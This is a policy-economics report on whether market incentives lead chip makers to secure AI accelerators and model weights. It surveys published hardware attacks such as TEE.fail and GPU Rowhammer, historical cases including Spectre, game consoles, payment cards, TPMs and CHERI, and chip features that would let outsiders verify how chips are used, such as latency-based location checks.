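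| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys for Intel's newer TEEs, and signing keys inside AMD's |

The low prices matter because people had assumed that such attacks needed a well-equipped laboratory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster: TEE.fail*, contrast the cost of their attack with an earlier figure of about $170,000. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the devices for the other two attacks at $50 to $1,000. A cost of $170,000 is small compared with a model worth $1 billion, but it would deter a curious technician. When the equipment costs $1,000, the main obstacle is physical access to the machine.

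Schneier (2025) writes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system. This requirement would stop many burglars, but not a dishonest operator, who already has that control. The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

TEE.fail affects AI chips through the processor beside them. With a stolen Intel key, Chuang's team could forge the processor's part of an attestation. They also presented a report from an NVIDIA GPU in another computer as if it came from their own machine. Together, these two steps let them run work without protection and still pass NVIDIA's checks. A developer's key server could then have sent the key to the developer's model weights to the wrong machine.

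The GPU itself is much harder to attack this way. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason besides speed for leaving the GPU's memory unencrypted: an attacker would have to open the chip's package and probe the connections inside. A later paper by Gu and colleagues adds that this would probably destroy the chip. Leaving out the encryption therefore seems a sensible saving. But the ordinary processor is then the weaker link, and better protection inside the GPU would do little until the processor is fixed. The published attacks are on Intel and AMD processors, while NVIDIA's newest racks use NVIDIA's own.

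Intel and AMD both replied that physical attacks were outside what their products promised to stop. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation. Intel (2025) did not plan to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public catalogue of security flaws, and advised customers to understand how well the machines they rely on are physically protected. Intel kept the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), after the attack of that name.

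The companies had stated these limits years earlier, but many customers used the products in ways the limits ruled out. Chuang and colleagues found that makers design server TEEs for data centres with an honest operator, whereas many applications use them precisely to avoid trusting the operator. Some blockchain networks, for example, let anyone join with a machine that passes attestation, wherever it is. The researchers extracted the master key that protected the contracts on one such network, Secret, which had a market value of $57 million. Secret's users had relied on a guarantee that Intel never gave. This is a milder form of the lemons problem, because the limits were public, but only an expert would have known what they meant.

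Neither company can easily fix the chips it has sold. Intel told the researchers that it couldn't change the encryption engine with an update. Software defences exist, but The Hacker News said they would probably be expensive. Some of the affected networks have instead started relying on other people's physical security, by checking that a machine is in a known cloud data centre or accepting only processors from an approved list.

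### When guards are cheaper than tamper-resistant chips

For a large data centre, relying on guards may be the right answer. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for letting trusted organisations vouch for machines, notes that these attacks require physical access, so a closely guarded site resists them well. Guards also prevent chip theft and damage to the power supply, which stronger memory encryption would not.

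Suppose a site has 100,000 AI chips, and extra guards, cameras and locked cages cost $10 million a year, or $100 per chip. A tamper-proof enclosure that costs $1,000 per chip and lasts three years would cost about $333 per chip each year. If the two work equally well, the ideal buyer hires the guards, and the absence of tamper-proof enclosures is not a market failure.

The comparison changes for a small site because guard costs depend more on the building than on the number of chips. If a hospital has 200 accelerators and good guarding costs $1 million a year, it pays $5,000 per chip, compared with about $333 for the enclosure. This matters for developers that install their models on customers' premises.

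Guards also can't protect customers from the cloud company that employs them. KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers developed the Battering RAM attack with colleagues in Birmingham, says that maintenance staff or large-scale government surveillance could provide a route to the motherboard, and that the attack leaves no trace. A cloud company can vet its technicians, but a customer can't do much about a company that is dishonest or whose government orders it to cooperate.

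More AI chips may end up in such places. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) expect developers to build many data centres outside the West because energy and permits are limited at home. They consider those sites especially vulnerable. Developers can keep their best models away from them, but then they lose business.

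Suppose a developer could earn $50 million a year from a site in a country it doesn't trust, but using the site would add two percentage points to the yearly chance of theft. With the same losses as before, the expected loss is $20 million a year for the developer and $200 million for society. The developer would use the site anyway, and would pay up to $20 million a year for chips that removed the risk. The ideal buyer would use the site only with such chips, and would pay up to $50 million a year for them. If the chips cost $30 million a year, the developer uses the site without them, which is a market failure.

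The same flaw in memory encryption can be harmless in one building and a market failure in another. Intel and AMD sell mostly the same processors for use in both, so many customers who don't need stronger protection would bear its cost. An optional mode like NVIDIA's would avoid some of that cost.

### Rowhammer, which an attacker can use from a distance

Guards don't stop customers who attack remotely. Rowhammer is a long-known weakness in ordinary memory, in which heavy use of some memory cells can change the contents of their neighbours. *GPUHammer* (2025) was the first to demonstrate it on a discrete NVIDIA graphics card, the RTX A6000. The University of Toronto researchers used it to reduce the accuracy of AI models.

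NVIDIA advised customers to switch on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra data so the card can repair small errors. AMD's *GPUHammer* pointed owners of AMD cards with similar memory to the same feature. On the A6000, ECC slows AI models by up to 10% and uses 6.25% of the memory.

Many customers don't use ECC. *GPUBreach* (2026), which describes a later attack that could take over the whole computer, found two cloud companies renting out cards with ECC switched off by default, and attributes this to the loss of speed and memory. Leaving it off was not necessarily careless. A customer that had a card to itself and wasn't running AI models had little reason to give up speed and memory for the protection, because nobody had yet shown an attack that would affect such a customer.

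The protection then turned out to be incomplete. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, caused between about 70,000 and 380,000 errors per gigabyte on four types of workstation card with ECC off, up to 23,500 times as many as GPUHammer. Even with ECC on, they took over an A6000's host computer after about four days of preparation. They could also crash the card about once an hour. They estimate from typical cloud repair times that repeated crashes would put a machine out of action for about five and a half hours a day.

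Lin's team couldn't run the ECC test on their other three cards because the cloud company that rented them out gave customers no way to switch ECC on. The missing option is a good candidate for a small market failure. Suppose four customers share a card that rents for $5,000 a year, and each would lose $100,000 in a break-in. If ECC slows the card by 10%, that costs about $500 a year. The ideal buyer would accept the slowdown if ECC cut the yearly chance of a break-in by just 0.125 percentage points. The cloud company would pay little of the combined $400,000 loss, but it could lose customers to a competitor whose cards are 10% faster.

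A careful customer can switch to a provider that offers ECC, and a customer with sole use of a card can judge the risk itself. The problem is therefore worst for customers who share a card and don't know how their provider has configured it. NVIDIA also bears some of the harm, which gives it its own reason to fix the problem. Lin and colleagues point out that a dishonest owner could use the attack to make a card qualify for free replacement as defective.

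In August 2026 NVIDIA updated its advice, which OSG (2026), a network that shares computing power among researchers, summarised for its members. The advice is to keep ECC on but not rely on it alone, restrict what the GPU can do to the rest of the computer, watch for unusual errors, and use data-centre products where more assurance is needed. Customers have to spend money or staff time on each of these steps, and the last also earns NVIDIA a bigger sale.

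Stronger error correction would help, but Lin and colleagues expect it to take up more memory and slow the card further. They saw no errors on the cards they tested that had high-bandwidth memory, the type that large data-centre accelerators use. That is reassuring for leading developers but not conclusive, because *GPUBreach* notes that NVIDIA's security notice lists its Hopper and Blackwell generations among those that may be affected.

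A company that buys a cheaper card and accepts the higher risk may be making a sensible choice. Data-centre cards cost more to make, so NVIDIA isn't simply disabling a security feature to push customers towards expensive products. But the choice is sensible only if the people whose data are on the card know about the risk.

### Side channels and tampered parts

The gaps described so far are well documented because researchers could buy or rent the hardware and publish their results. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich, who consulted 21 experts, think more serious gaps have received less attention. They name side channels, supply-chain tampering, and the covert removal of weights from a data centre. These attacks generally require a state's resources, and responsibility for preventing them is split among several companies.

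IAPS judges that today's AI hardware is "likely poorly defended" against side channels. This is uncertain because the designs are secret, and NVIDIA or a hyperscaler may have tested them thoroughly without publishing the results. Nobody outside these companies can say what a fix would cost or how much it would slow the chip, so the ideal buyer can't yet decide whether to pay for a fix.

The ideal buyer would still want to find out, because a $20 million study costs little compared with a $2.5 billion fleet. If a theft would cost society $10 billion, the study pays for itself if its findings cut the chance of theft by 0.2 percentage points, before counting the cost of any repairs. For a developer that would lose $1 billion, the findings would have to cut the chance by two percentage points, and competitors using the same chip would benefit without paying. The market is therefore more likely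 to undersupply research into side channels than proven repairs with a known price.

Tampering can happen before a chip or a part reaches the guarded building. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich worry about cables, cooling and power equipment as well as chips, especially those made in China. A buyer can pay more for parts from a trusted supplier, and the ideal buyer would sometimes do so. But checking that a finished chip matches its published design is still an open challenge, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which draws on 18 expert interviews. The paper also describes untrusted suppliers as one of the most severe problems for security features built into chips, and says that states may have to replace chips that turn out to be insecure.

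That paper's standard is higher than most customers need. It is about what would convince rival governments that neither side was cheating. China would hardly accept NVIDIA's word for what is inside an American chip, but a bank in New York usually would. For the bank, a certificate from NVIDIA is a cheap substitute for an inspection that nobody can yet perform at scale.

Better chips also add little security until a developer has closed the easier ways to steal its weights, and much more after that. If Thiergart's estimate was right, most developers had not yet closed them, so even the ideal buyer would have spent first on staff vetting and network security.

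## What do earlier hardware security problems show about markets?

AI accelerators are too new to show how their market will deal with a serious flaw over ten or fifteen years. Memory chips, processors, game consoles, phones and payment cards have longer histories, and they make rough natural experiments because they differ in who lost money when security failed, whether buyers could judge the security, and whether one firm controlled the whole product. They are also a biased sample, since a flaw that a company quietly fixes before anyone else notices doesn't become a famous case.

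### Rowhammer and the dispute over whose job it was

*Rowhammer* (Cojocar and Leong, 2026), an article by two Intel employees, reports that Intel saw Rowhammer failures in 2012. Academic researchers published the flaw in 2014 and demonstrated a working attack in 2015. At first, a computer owner's only defense was to refresh the memory more often, which means recharging every cell before its charge leaks away. Hastings and Sethumadhavan note that doubling the refresh rate wasn't enough. In the worst case, the rate had to rise sevenfold, which would have made the memory much slower and used more energy.

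Memory makers could have built a better defence into their chips, and processor makers could have built one into the memory controller, the circuit that sends commands to the memory, so each side could plausibly say it was the other's job. Hastings and Sethumadhavan credit JEDEC, the industry's standards body, with breaking the deadlock. A memory maker can't ignore JEDEC, because hardly anyone would buy memory that didn't work with standard processors. JEDEC's members also include large buyers of memory, such as cloud and defence companies, which stand to lose more from an attack than the makers do.

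JEDEC's 2014 standard for low-power memory included an optional Rowhammer defence that refreshed the rows next to any heavily used row. Memory makers kept their versions secret, and researchers later defeated two of the three they tested. In early 2020 JEDEC replaced the defence with refresh management. Under this scheme, the memory controller counts accesses and, past a threshold, sends a command that gives the memory time to refresh the threatened rows. Hastings and Sethumadhavan thought this might eliminate Rowhammer.

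DDR5, the current standard for desktop and server memory, has not solved the Rowhammer problem. JEDEC included a defence called refresh management in the standard, but it works only if the processor sends the command. *McSee* (Jattke, Marazzi and colleagues, 2025) used an oscilloscope to record the traffic between processors and memory, and found that neither Intel's nor AMD's processors sent the command, although a third of the DDR5 devices in the test required it. Intel relied on a different defence of its own. *Phoenix* (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues, 2026) got past the defences inside the memory and caused errors on all 15 DDR5 devices tested, all of them made by SK Hynix.

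JEDEC's latest defense against Rowhammer is for the memory to count accesses to every row. Google helped define this feature, which supports the idea that big buyers push the standards body to act. But in September 2025 current DDR5 systems still lacked it, according to Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem*, and Cojocar and Leong describe it as optional in DDR5. Buyers would also have to accept a slower machine. *From Fleet to Lab* (Taneja and Qureshi, 2026) puts the slowdown at about 8.4% even when nobody is attacking. SecurityWeek gives the same figure for tripling the refresh rate to stop the Phoenix attack. As with error correction on GPUs, the slowdown is easier to justify on a server that strangers share.

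Buyers have had little help choosing safer memory. Loughlin, Saroiu and colleagues complain in *Stop! Hammer time* that memory makers claimed to have prevented Rowhammer but revealed little about how. Cojocar and Leong acknowledge that standard memory testing has not usually covered resistance to Rowhammer. More than a decade after the first attacks, Intel now works with independent laboratories to identify memory that the laboratories have assessed for this resistance.

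Microsoft built its own defence, called Sigries. It designs the Cobalt 200 processor for its Azure cloud, so it decides how the memory controller works. It would also presumably lose customers if one tenant could corrupt another's data. Sigries tracks a few dozen heavily used rows in each section of memory. If a program uses too many rows to track, Sigries switches to refreshing the neighbours of randomly chosen rows. Ordinary programs stay below that limit and lose no speed.

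Taneja and Qureshi found a weakness in the switch back to tracking. A row may already have been accessed hundreds of times by then, but its new count starts at zero. They calculate that an attacker who targets many sections in turn could cause a failure in about a second, compared with 13 years if the processor always used random refreshing. They had to infer the settings, which Microsoft hasn't published, so the deployed version may be stronger. Microsoft had the motive and the control to build a defence but still seems to have made a mistake. Outsiders found it because Microsoft had published a description of the design.

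### Spectre and Meltdown

On 3 January 2018, two processor flaws, Spectre and Meltdown, became public. Spectre affected nearly every modern processor, while Meltdown mainly affected Intel's. To save time, processors predict what a program will do next and start that work early. In a Spectre attack, the attacker trains the processor to predict wrongly and access secret data. The processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small, fast memory, and the attacker can read them by timing later accesses. Meltdown worked because Intel's processors let a program briefly use data it wasn't allowed to read and blocked the access only afterwards.

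Hastings and Sethumadhavan argue that processor makers were in a prisoner's dilemma over Spectre, with no equivalent of JEDEC, the memory industry's standards body, to make them all act together. Spectre exploits speculative execution, in which a processor guesses what it will need to do next. In 2020 the only sure defence was to turn this off, which would have made processors far slower. Makers have since added partial protections, but in 2025 SecurityWeek reported a new Spectre attack, VMScape, that broke the isolation between cloud customers.

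The dilemma may explain less than it seems to. Hastings and Sethumadhavan generally blame incentives rather than engineering, but they also say that engineers have not solved Spectre. If the only complete fix greatly slows the processor, even a buyer who bore all the harm might refuse it. The market failure would then be too little research into fixes that slow processors less, which is harder to show.

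The industry handled Meltdown better than Spectre. Operating-system makers released a patch that hid the system's own memory from ordinary programs, though it slowed computers down. Mainstream newspapers covered the flaw, and buyers could avoid it by choosing AMD's processors, which were not affected. Later in 2018, Intel announced processors with fixes built into the silicon. Hastings and Sethumadhavan see this as a case where market forces worked without a regulator. But Meltdown was also easier for Intel to fix. Hastings and Sethumadhavan describe it as simply a bug, whereas Spectre exploits a technique that all fast processors rely on for their speed. The better outcome therefore can't be credited to competition alone.

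Publicity also depends on somebody telling buyers about a flaw. Hastings and Sethumadhavan point out that Intel knew about a later group of related flaws for over a year before the public did, and kept selling affected chips in the meantime.

### What the flaws cost Intel

Fortune (2018) reported that Intel's shares fell 7% on 3 January before closing about 3% down, while AMD's closed 5% up. *No Financial Meltdown* (2018), by the economic think tank Bruegel, describes this as a light punishment. It puts Intel's fall at 5% before the price stabilised, whereas Volkswagen's shares lost almost 40% in a week after its diesel scandal. Bruegel inferred that the stock market gives makers of essential hardware little reason to make it secure, because others bear much of the cost when it isn't. Companies such as Microsoft had to write the patches, and customers had to test them.

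Comparing Intel with Volkswagen is a little unfair, as Bruegel partly concedes. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests, while Intel made a mistake that the whole industry missed for 20 years. Bruegel also doubts that more competition would have prevented the mistake. A company can spend a lot of money looking for flaws that turn out not to exist.

Investors expected AMD to benefit. Its shares had risen nearly 20% by 11 January, according to a second report by Fortune (2018). That day, AMD said its processors were susceptible to both variants of Spectre. It had earlier called its risk from one of them "near zero". A company that gains customers by looking safer has a reason to look as safe as possible, so even well-publicised comparisons between competitors need checking.

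Intel's revenue still rose to a record $70.8 billion in 2018, with fourth-quarter revenue up 9% on the year before (Intel, 2019). Intel might have sold even more without the flaws, but a patch that slows a data centre can also lead its owner to buy more processors, and many of those customers would have bought them from Intel.

By 15 February 2018 Intel faced 32 class actions, 30 from customers and two from shareholders, according to CyberScoop's *Intel faces 32 class action suits stemming from Spectre and Meltdown*. The customers objected that Intel had learned of the flaws in mid-2017 and kept selling the chips. Companies often keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix, so that criminals can't use it first. At one stage the customers alleged that Intel had extended the secrecy to protect its holiday sales, but according to Inside Privacy, the court later decided they had dropped that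 argument. The court found that selling chips during a normal period of secrecy was not unfair enough to support their claim, and it dismissed the case in July 2022.

An American appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, agreed the next year in *In re Intel Corp.* (2023). It accepted that security might matter to buyers. But under California law, Intel had to disclose the flaws only if they affected the processor's central function, and the customers' processors had never stopped computing. The lower court had also observed that nobody had exploited the flaws.

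The decision doesn't bind later courts, and a customer who loses money in a real attack would have a stronger case. Somebody who buys an accelerator for its confidential mode could argue that security is central to the product. The maker could reply, as Intel and AMD did after the attacks on their TEEs, that it never promised to stop that kind of attack.

### Companies that paid for their own failures

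Game consoles have had strong hardware security for longer than most servers. Console makers often earn little on the hardware and make their money from games, so piracy directly reduces their income. They also have to defend the console against its owner, who has unlimited physical access to it.

In 2002, a year after Microsoft released the first Xbox, a graduate student named Andrew Huang extracted a secret key from it by tapping the connection between two of its chips. Microsoft's next console, the Xbox 360 of 2005, kept its keys inside the processor and encrypted sensitive parts of its memory, a decade before Intel sold SGX. Pirates instead changed the software in the less secure disc drive so that the console accepted copied games. Microsoft designed the Xbox One, released in 2013, so that hacking it would cost more than a hacker would save on games, and it resisted piracy for more than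 a decade.

Nintendo had a harder time with the Switch's processor, which it bought from NVIDIA. In 2018 researchers published a flaw in the processor's start-up code. NVIDIA had built that code permanently into the silicon, so Nintendo couldn't repair the millions of consoles it had already sold. Nintendo bore the loss and so had a strong incentive to act, but all it could do was ship new consoles with a corrected chip.

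Console security protects the maker's revenue, often against the customer's wishes, so it shows that a company will pay for tamper resistance when its own money is at stake. It is much weaker evidence that a company will pay to protect anyone else.

Securing **payment cards** required cooperation between thousands of banks and shops. A magnetic stripe carries the same data each time, so a thief can copy it onto another card. A chip holds a secret key and produces a new code for each payment. But chip cards help little until shops have terminals that read them. Shops had little reason to buy these terminals while banks covered most losses from counterfeit cards.

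The card networks changed the rules so that whichever side of a transaction lacked chip technology paid for fraud that chips could have prevented. Britain made the change in January 2005. In-person fraud at British shops fell from about £219 million in 2004 to £73 million in 2007. Over the same period, fraud by phone, mail and internet, where the chip doesn't help, rose from about £151 million to £291 million. Total card fraud rose slightly, from £505 million to £535 million. Online shopping was growing anyway, so thieves switching methods account for only part of the increase in phone, mail and internet fraud.

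American banks and shops could have used the same chip technology but mostly kept magnetic stripes until the card networks shifted liability in the United States in October 2015. Visa counted 392,000 American merchant locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and 3.7 million by mid-2019. It said counterfeit fraud had fallen 87% at merchants that had upgraded. The networks gave petrol stations until April 2021 because their pumps were expensive to replace.

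The card networks could shift liability because banks and shops had already agreed to follow their rules. They also didn't need to measure each terminal's security, since anybody could see whether it read chips. Liability is harder to shift when the parties can't agree on what counts as adequate protection.

**Apple's phones** are a less obvious case, because the victim of a hacked phone is its owner. But hacks also damage Apple's reputation, which matters because the company uses privacy as a selling point. In September 2025, after five years of work, Apple introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. The phone gives each small block of memory a secret tag, and a program must present the matching tag to use the block. If a bug makes a program try to use the wrong block, the tags usually don't match and the processor stops it. Apple's main target was spyware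 that companies sell to governments for use against a small number of people.

The underlying method came from the chip-design firm Arm. Google's Pixel phones had supported a version since 2023, but Google left it off by default. Apple could turn its version on for the core of the operating system because it designs the processor, the operating system and the phone, and can redesign each to reduce the loss of speed. Few buyers could judge the result for themselves, so they seem to have relied on Apple's brand. That works only for a company with a reputation worth protecting and enough profit to pay for the engineering.

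### Features that needed a push

A trusted platform module (TPM) is a small security chip, or an equivalent part of the main processor, that stores keys and records which software a computer starts. PC makers installed TPMs in many business computers from the mid-2000s, at a cost of perhaps a dollar or two each. From 2007, Windows could use them to protect encrypted disks. Most owners did little with them for years. Software companies couldn't assume that a customer had a working TPM, and customers had little reason to turn one on while little software needed it.

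Microsoft broke this circle by requiring TPMs. From July 2016 it required makers of new Windows 10 computers to include the current version, TPM 2.0, and in October 2021 it made TPM 2.0 a requirement for Windows 11. Many owners then found that their computers already had a TPM 2.0 that was switched off in the settings.

This change didn't need a government mandate, but it did need a company with Microsoft's power over the PC market, and PC owners bore some of the cost. When Microsoft ended normal support for Windows 10 in October 2025, people whose older machines didn't meet Windows 11's requirements had to replace them, enrol in extended updates (sometimes for a fee), switch operating systems, or go without security updates.

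CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and its partners, has had no such sponsor. It targets the same kind of bug as Apple's memory tags do. Programs find their data with pointers, which are addresses in memory, and a faulty program can use one to reach data it shouldn't. CHERI replaces pointers with "capabilities", which also record how much memory the program may reach and what it may do there, and the processor checks these limits. The potential benefit is large. *CHERI technology for cyber security* (2025), from the British technology department (DSIT), cites research by Google and Microsoft that attributes 70% of vulnerabilities to memory bugs.

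In January 2019, the UK government announced £70 million for a programme called Digital Security by Design and expected at least £117 million from industry. It later added £13.5 million. UKRI, the public research funder, reports £270 million in recognised industry investment on its page about the completed programme, *Digital security by design*. The money paid for the Morello board, a prototype computer from Arm, and for research, software and trials.

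UKRI's *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025), which the consultancy RSM wrote, explains why the government thought the market had failed. Hardware makers won't build a processor that has no software, because nobody would buy it, and software developers won't write for a processor that doesn't exist. Customers don't ask for either, since most are unaware of the risk. The report concludes that no single organisation had a commercial reason to solve the problem.

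In a presentation on the programme, Goodacre (2024) recalls that UKRI asked British industry in 2018 which problems a public fund could help to solve, and that companies described a failure in market dynamics. Their answers were part of the evidence for the programme, although companies hoping for a grant are unlikely to say that the market is working well. Even so, the programme's rationale is consistent with what happened next.

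The programme's plan was for Arm to adopt CHERI in a standard design, which phone makers and their operating systems would then spread. The evaluation found that the technology worked but that this route was unlikely in the medium term. It would require updating an enormous amount of software, which nobody would do unless a major phone or software company demanded it. The University of Cambridge's *Is digital security by design possible?* had observed at the start that the programme's £70 million was tiny compared with the revenue of the companies it was meant to influence; Apple then took in about that much every four hours.

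CHERI has done better in microcontrollers, the small processors inside cars, sensors and industrial equipment, which run far less software. Codasip, a processor-design company, added CHERI to one of its processors in 2023 after a customer showed interest. By mid-2025 three companies had announced CHERI products, but none was on sale yet. The government then tried to create demand as well as supply, offering up to £3 million to companies developing CHERI chips and up to £1.5 million for a contractor to find their first customers. A larger funding round followed, described in UKRI's *£21 million backing for technology to stop cyberattackers*.

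Public money may not have caused all of the £270 million in industry spending. Of the £238 million in the evaluation's earlier count, nearly £132 million was "aligned" investment in work beyond the funded projects, mostly by large companies such as Google and Microsoft. The companies might have done some of that work anyway, and the evaluators decided they couldn't build a comparison group to find out.

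### How well does the pattern fit AI chips?

| Case | Who lost when security failed? | Could buyers judge the security? | Who could make the change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rowhammer | Mostly users | Rarely | Memory and processor makers, together | Partial fixes after a decade |
| Spectre | Mostly users | Rarely | Each processor maker, at a cost in speed | Partial fixes |
| Meltdown | Users, and briefly Intel's investors | Yes, after the publicity | Intel | New chips within a year |
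| Consoles | The console maker | It hardly mattered | The console maker | Heavy investment |
| Payment cards | Whichever side lacked chips | Yes | Card networks, through their rules | Rapid adoption |
| Apple's phones | Users and Apple's reputation | Mostly through the brand | Apple | On by default |
| TPMs | Mostly users | Rarely | Microsoft | Little use, then a requirement |
| CHERI | Mostly users | Rarely | Chip and software companies, together | Stalled in phones |

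Companies invested in security most readily when they bore the loss themselves and controlled the product. What buyers knew mattered less when the maker had its own reason to act, as console makers did. Where several companies had to act together, someone needed the power to set terms for the rest. The card networks could charge anyone who held back, but JEDEC couldn't make processor makers use a standard it wrote.

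NVIDIA increasingly resembles Apple, now that its newest racks no longer depend on processors from Intel or AMD. That makes a long dispute like Rowhammer's less likely, although NVIDIA still buys its memory from other companies. NVIDIA does not bear the loss when a customer's model is stolen, so its incentive to protect models depends on customers asking for it. The history of TPMs is a reason for caution even when a security feature is already in every chip. Customers have to turn on NVIDIA's confidential mode, and no company yet requires it for running popular AI software.

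Google's TPUs still lacked confidential computing in late 2025, even though Google should have been the company most likely to add it. It designs the chips, runs the cloud that hosts them and owns the Gemini models that run on them. The feature was probably missing because Google is both Gemini's owner and the operator of the machines. A company in that position has good reason to keep out thieves and isolate its customers from one another, as Microsoft tried to do with Cobalt, but less reason to build protection against itself.

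A published flaw in an AI accelerator would probably lead to less competition than Meltdown did. A customer could move from Intel to AMD without rewriting its software, because both companies' processors run the same programs. NVIDIA's customers depend more on its software and may not find enough chips elsewhere. A flaw in one maker's accelerators would have to be very serious to make many customers switch.

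Theft costs AI developers money directly, as it does console makers. But the worst harm from a stolen model could fall on people outside the industry. The payment networks moved losses between banks and shops that had all signed contracts with them. Someone whose hospital is shut down by an attacker using stolen weights has no contract with the developer, the cloud company or the chip maker, so no private network can make any of those companies pay for the harm.

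## Does commercial demand extend to features that let outsiders check how chips are used?

People harmed by a stolen model can't make the chip maker pay for the damage, but a government could demand chips that are easier to police. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a chip feature that lets outsiders verify or limit how the chip is used, or where. It might report the chip's location to an export official, or stop the chip from working without a licence. These features need a root of trust and attestation, which NVIDIA's customers already pay for when they buy a chip with confidential computing. Much of the engineering is therefore the same, but customers who buy confidential computing for its protection may not want outsiders to check how they use their chips.

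### Protecting the owner and constraining the owner

Secure boot and a lock that stops a chip when a government licence expires both rely on a circuit with a secret key and a signature check. Secure boot protects the chip's owner by keeping out an intruder's firmware, while the lock constrains the owner. The important difference to the owner is who controls the check and what they can do with the result.

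Location tracking can help a chip's owner protect it or help outsiders check how it is used. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites two sources who say that Alphabet, Google's parent company, tracks its own TPUs to guard against theft and other security breaches. Google presumably finds this worth paying for. Sending the same signals to the US Commerce Department, which enforces export controls, would add little to Google's security, and Google might have to explain a chip in the wrong place.

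Some buyers would pay extra for chips without features that could restrict their use. Suppose a foreign company spends $2.5 billion a year on chips and sees a 2% chance each year that the U.S. government will switch them all off for a year. Its expected loss is $50 million a year, before counting lost customers, so it would pay up to that much extra for chips without a remote switch. A U.S. buyer would probably worry much less about a shutoff.

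Owners accept constraints on their hardware when they get something in return. Cloud companies buy confidential computing, which stops them from reading their tenants' data, because tenants will pay for it. People buy game consoles for the games, even though the consoles restrict what they can run.

Chip designers may also want to restrict how customers use their chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that some customers have bought large numbers of NVIDIA's gaming GPUs and connected them to train AI, in breach of NVIDIA's terms of service. A chip that could detect this would help NVIDIA keep its cheaper products out of data centres. NVIDIA imposed a similar restriction in 2021, when it halved the speed at which a new gaming card could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, but it then accidentally released software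 that removed the limit.

The paper, which came out of a workshop in August 2024, describes four main mechanisms. Their value to the owner varies a great deal.

| Mechanism | What outsiders could do | What the owner might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on training and use | Check how much computing a developer used, or test a model without seeing its weights | Proof for auditors that keeps the weights secret |
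| Checks on how chips are connected | Verify or limit the size of a cluster | Encrypted links that also protect the weights |
| Location verification | Find chips that have left their approved country | Warning of theft and easier export paperwork |
| Offline licensing | Stop a chip that has no valid licence | Very little, unless it is a condition of getting the chip |

### Could verification pay for itself, as the odometer did?

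Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple make the optimistic case by comparing verification in AI to the odometer in a used car. In Akerlof's market for lemons, good cars go unsold because buyers can't recognise them. An odometer stops sellers from lying about mileage, so buyers can safely offer more for a car that has been driven less, which benefits honest sellers.

An AI developer could benefit from a trustworthy record in a similar way. It might use the record to prove to a hospital that it had not trained a model on patients' data, and so win a contract it could not have won with only a promise.

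Even so, Ammann and Dalrymple expect no company to build such a system alone. The first company to do so would pay for the design, but the system's records would be worth little until customers and auditors learned to use them, and by then competitors could offer compatible systems. CHERI got stuck in a similar way, with chip makers and software companies each waiting for the other.

The comparison is weaker when the record is for a government. A used-car buyer reads the odometer and then pays more for the car, but an official who wants to know how much computing a developer has used doesn't buy the chips. Neither does a foreign rival who wants proof that the developer is keeping to an agreement. Unless these governments pay the chips' owner in some other way, the record brings in no extra money.

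Drivers use odometers to plan maintenance, so carmakers had a reason to fit them whether or not anyone checked them at resale. Sellers could still wind them back, and in 1972 the United States made tampering a federal offence. A mechanism that lets outsiders check how AI chips are used would likewise spread more easily as part of a tool that owners already want, but it might still need a law against tampering.

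### Why constraints are harder to build

O'Gara and colleagues list physical tampering as one of the main unsolved problems. Tampering is harder to prevent when the feature constrains the chip's owner. A company that wants to protect its own chips can put them in a guarded building. But guards employed by the owner won't stop the owner from tampering, and the owner may have years of unsupervised access to the chip.

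Securing chips against their owner costs more than securing them for the owner. In the earlier example, the owner of 100,000 chips could guard them for $10 million a year, while tamper-proof enclosures would cost about $33 million. An owner who wants protection can choose the guards, but a government that doesn't trust the owner needs to use the enclosures, send its own inspectors, or tolerate some cheating.

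Privacy is another obstacle. A developer might have to show that it stayed within a limit on computing power without revealing how it trained the model, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let governments spy on legitimate work. The mechanism also has to work with many chip designs and many ways of connecting chips.

New hardware takes years to reach customers, so the paper argues that research should start before governments know exactly what they need. It describes the mechanisms as tools that governments and developers could later choose whether to use. This is a sensible argument for research, but chip designers will be hard to persuade, because few customers will pay extra for a feature that a regulator might want five years from now.

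The paper's best commercial argument is that verification could give chip companies more customers. If officials could see where exported chips were, they would have less reason to extend export controls to countries that smugglers route chips through. O'Gara and colleagues concede that governments might need extreme confidence in the mechanism before they relaxed existing controls. Commercial demand for verification also depends on export controls, because a company that may sell to anyone gains nothing from an easier export licence.

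### How a ping shows where a chip is

Location verification is the cheapest way to test whether anyone will pay for a constraint on their chips, since much of it can run on existing hardware. In the usual proposal, a server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and sends back. Because no signal travels faster than light, the round-trip time limits how far the chip can be from the landmark.

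If the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip needs at least p milliseconds to sign, and signals travel v kilometres per millisecond, the distance d satisfies

d ≤ v(t − p)/2.

The formula divides by two because the signal travels both ways. In optical fibre, v is about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a reply after 5 milliseconds, and signing takes at least 1 millisecond. The chip is then within 200 × 4/2 = 400 kilometres. A reply from the Chinese island of Hainan, roughly 2,000 kilometres away, would take at least 21 milliseconds, so the chip isn't in China.

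A cautious official would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, in case a smuggler had a faster link than ordinary fibre. That raises the limit to 600 kilometres, which still rules out Hainan.

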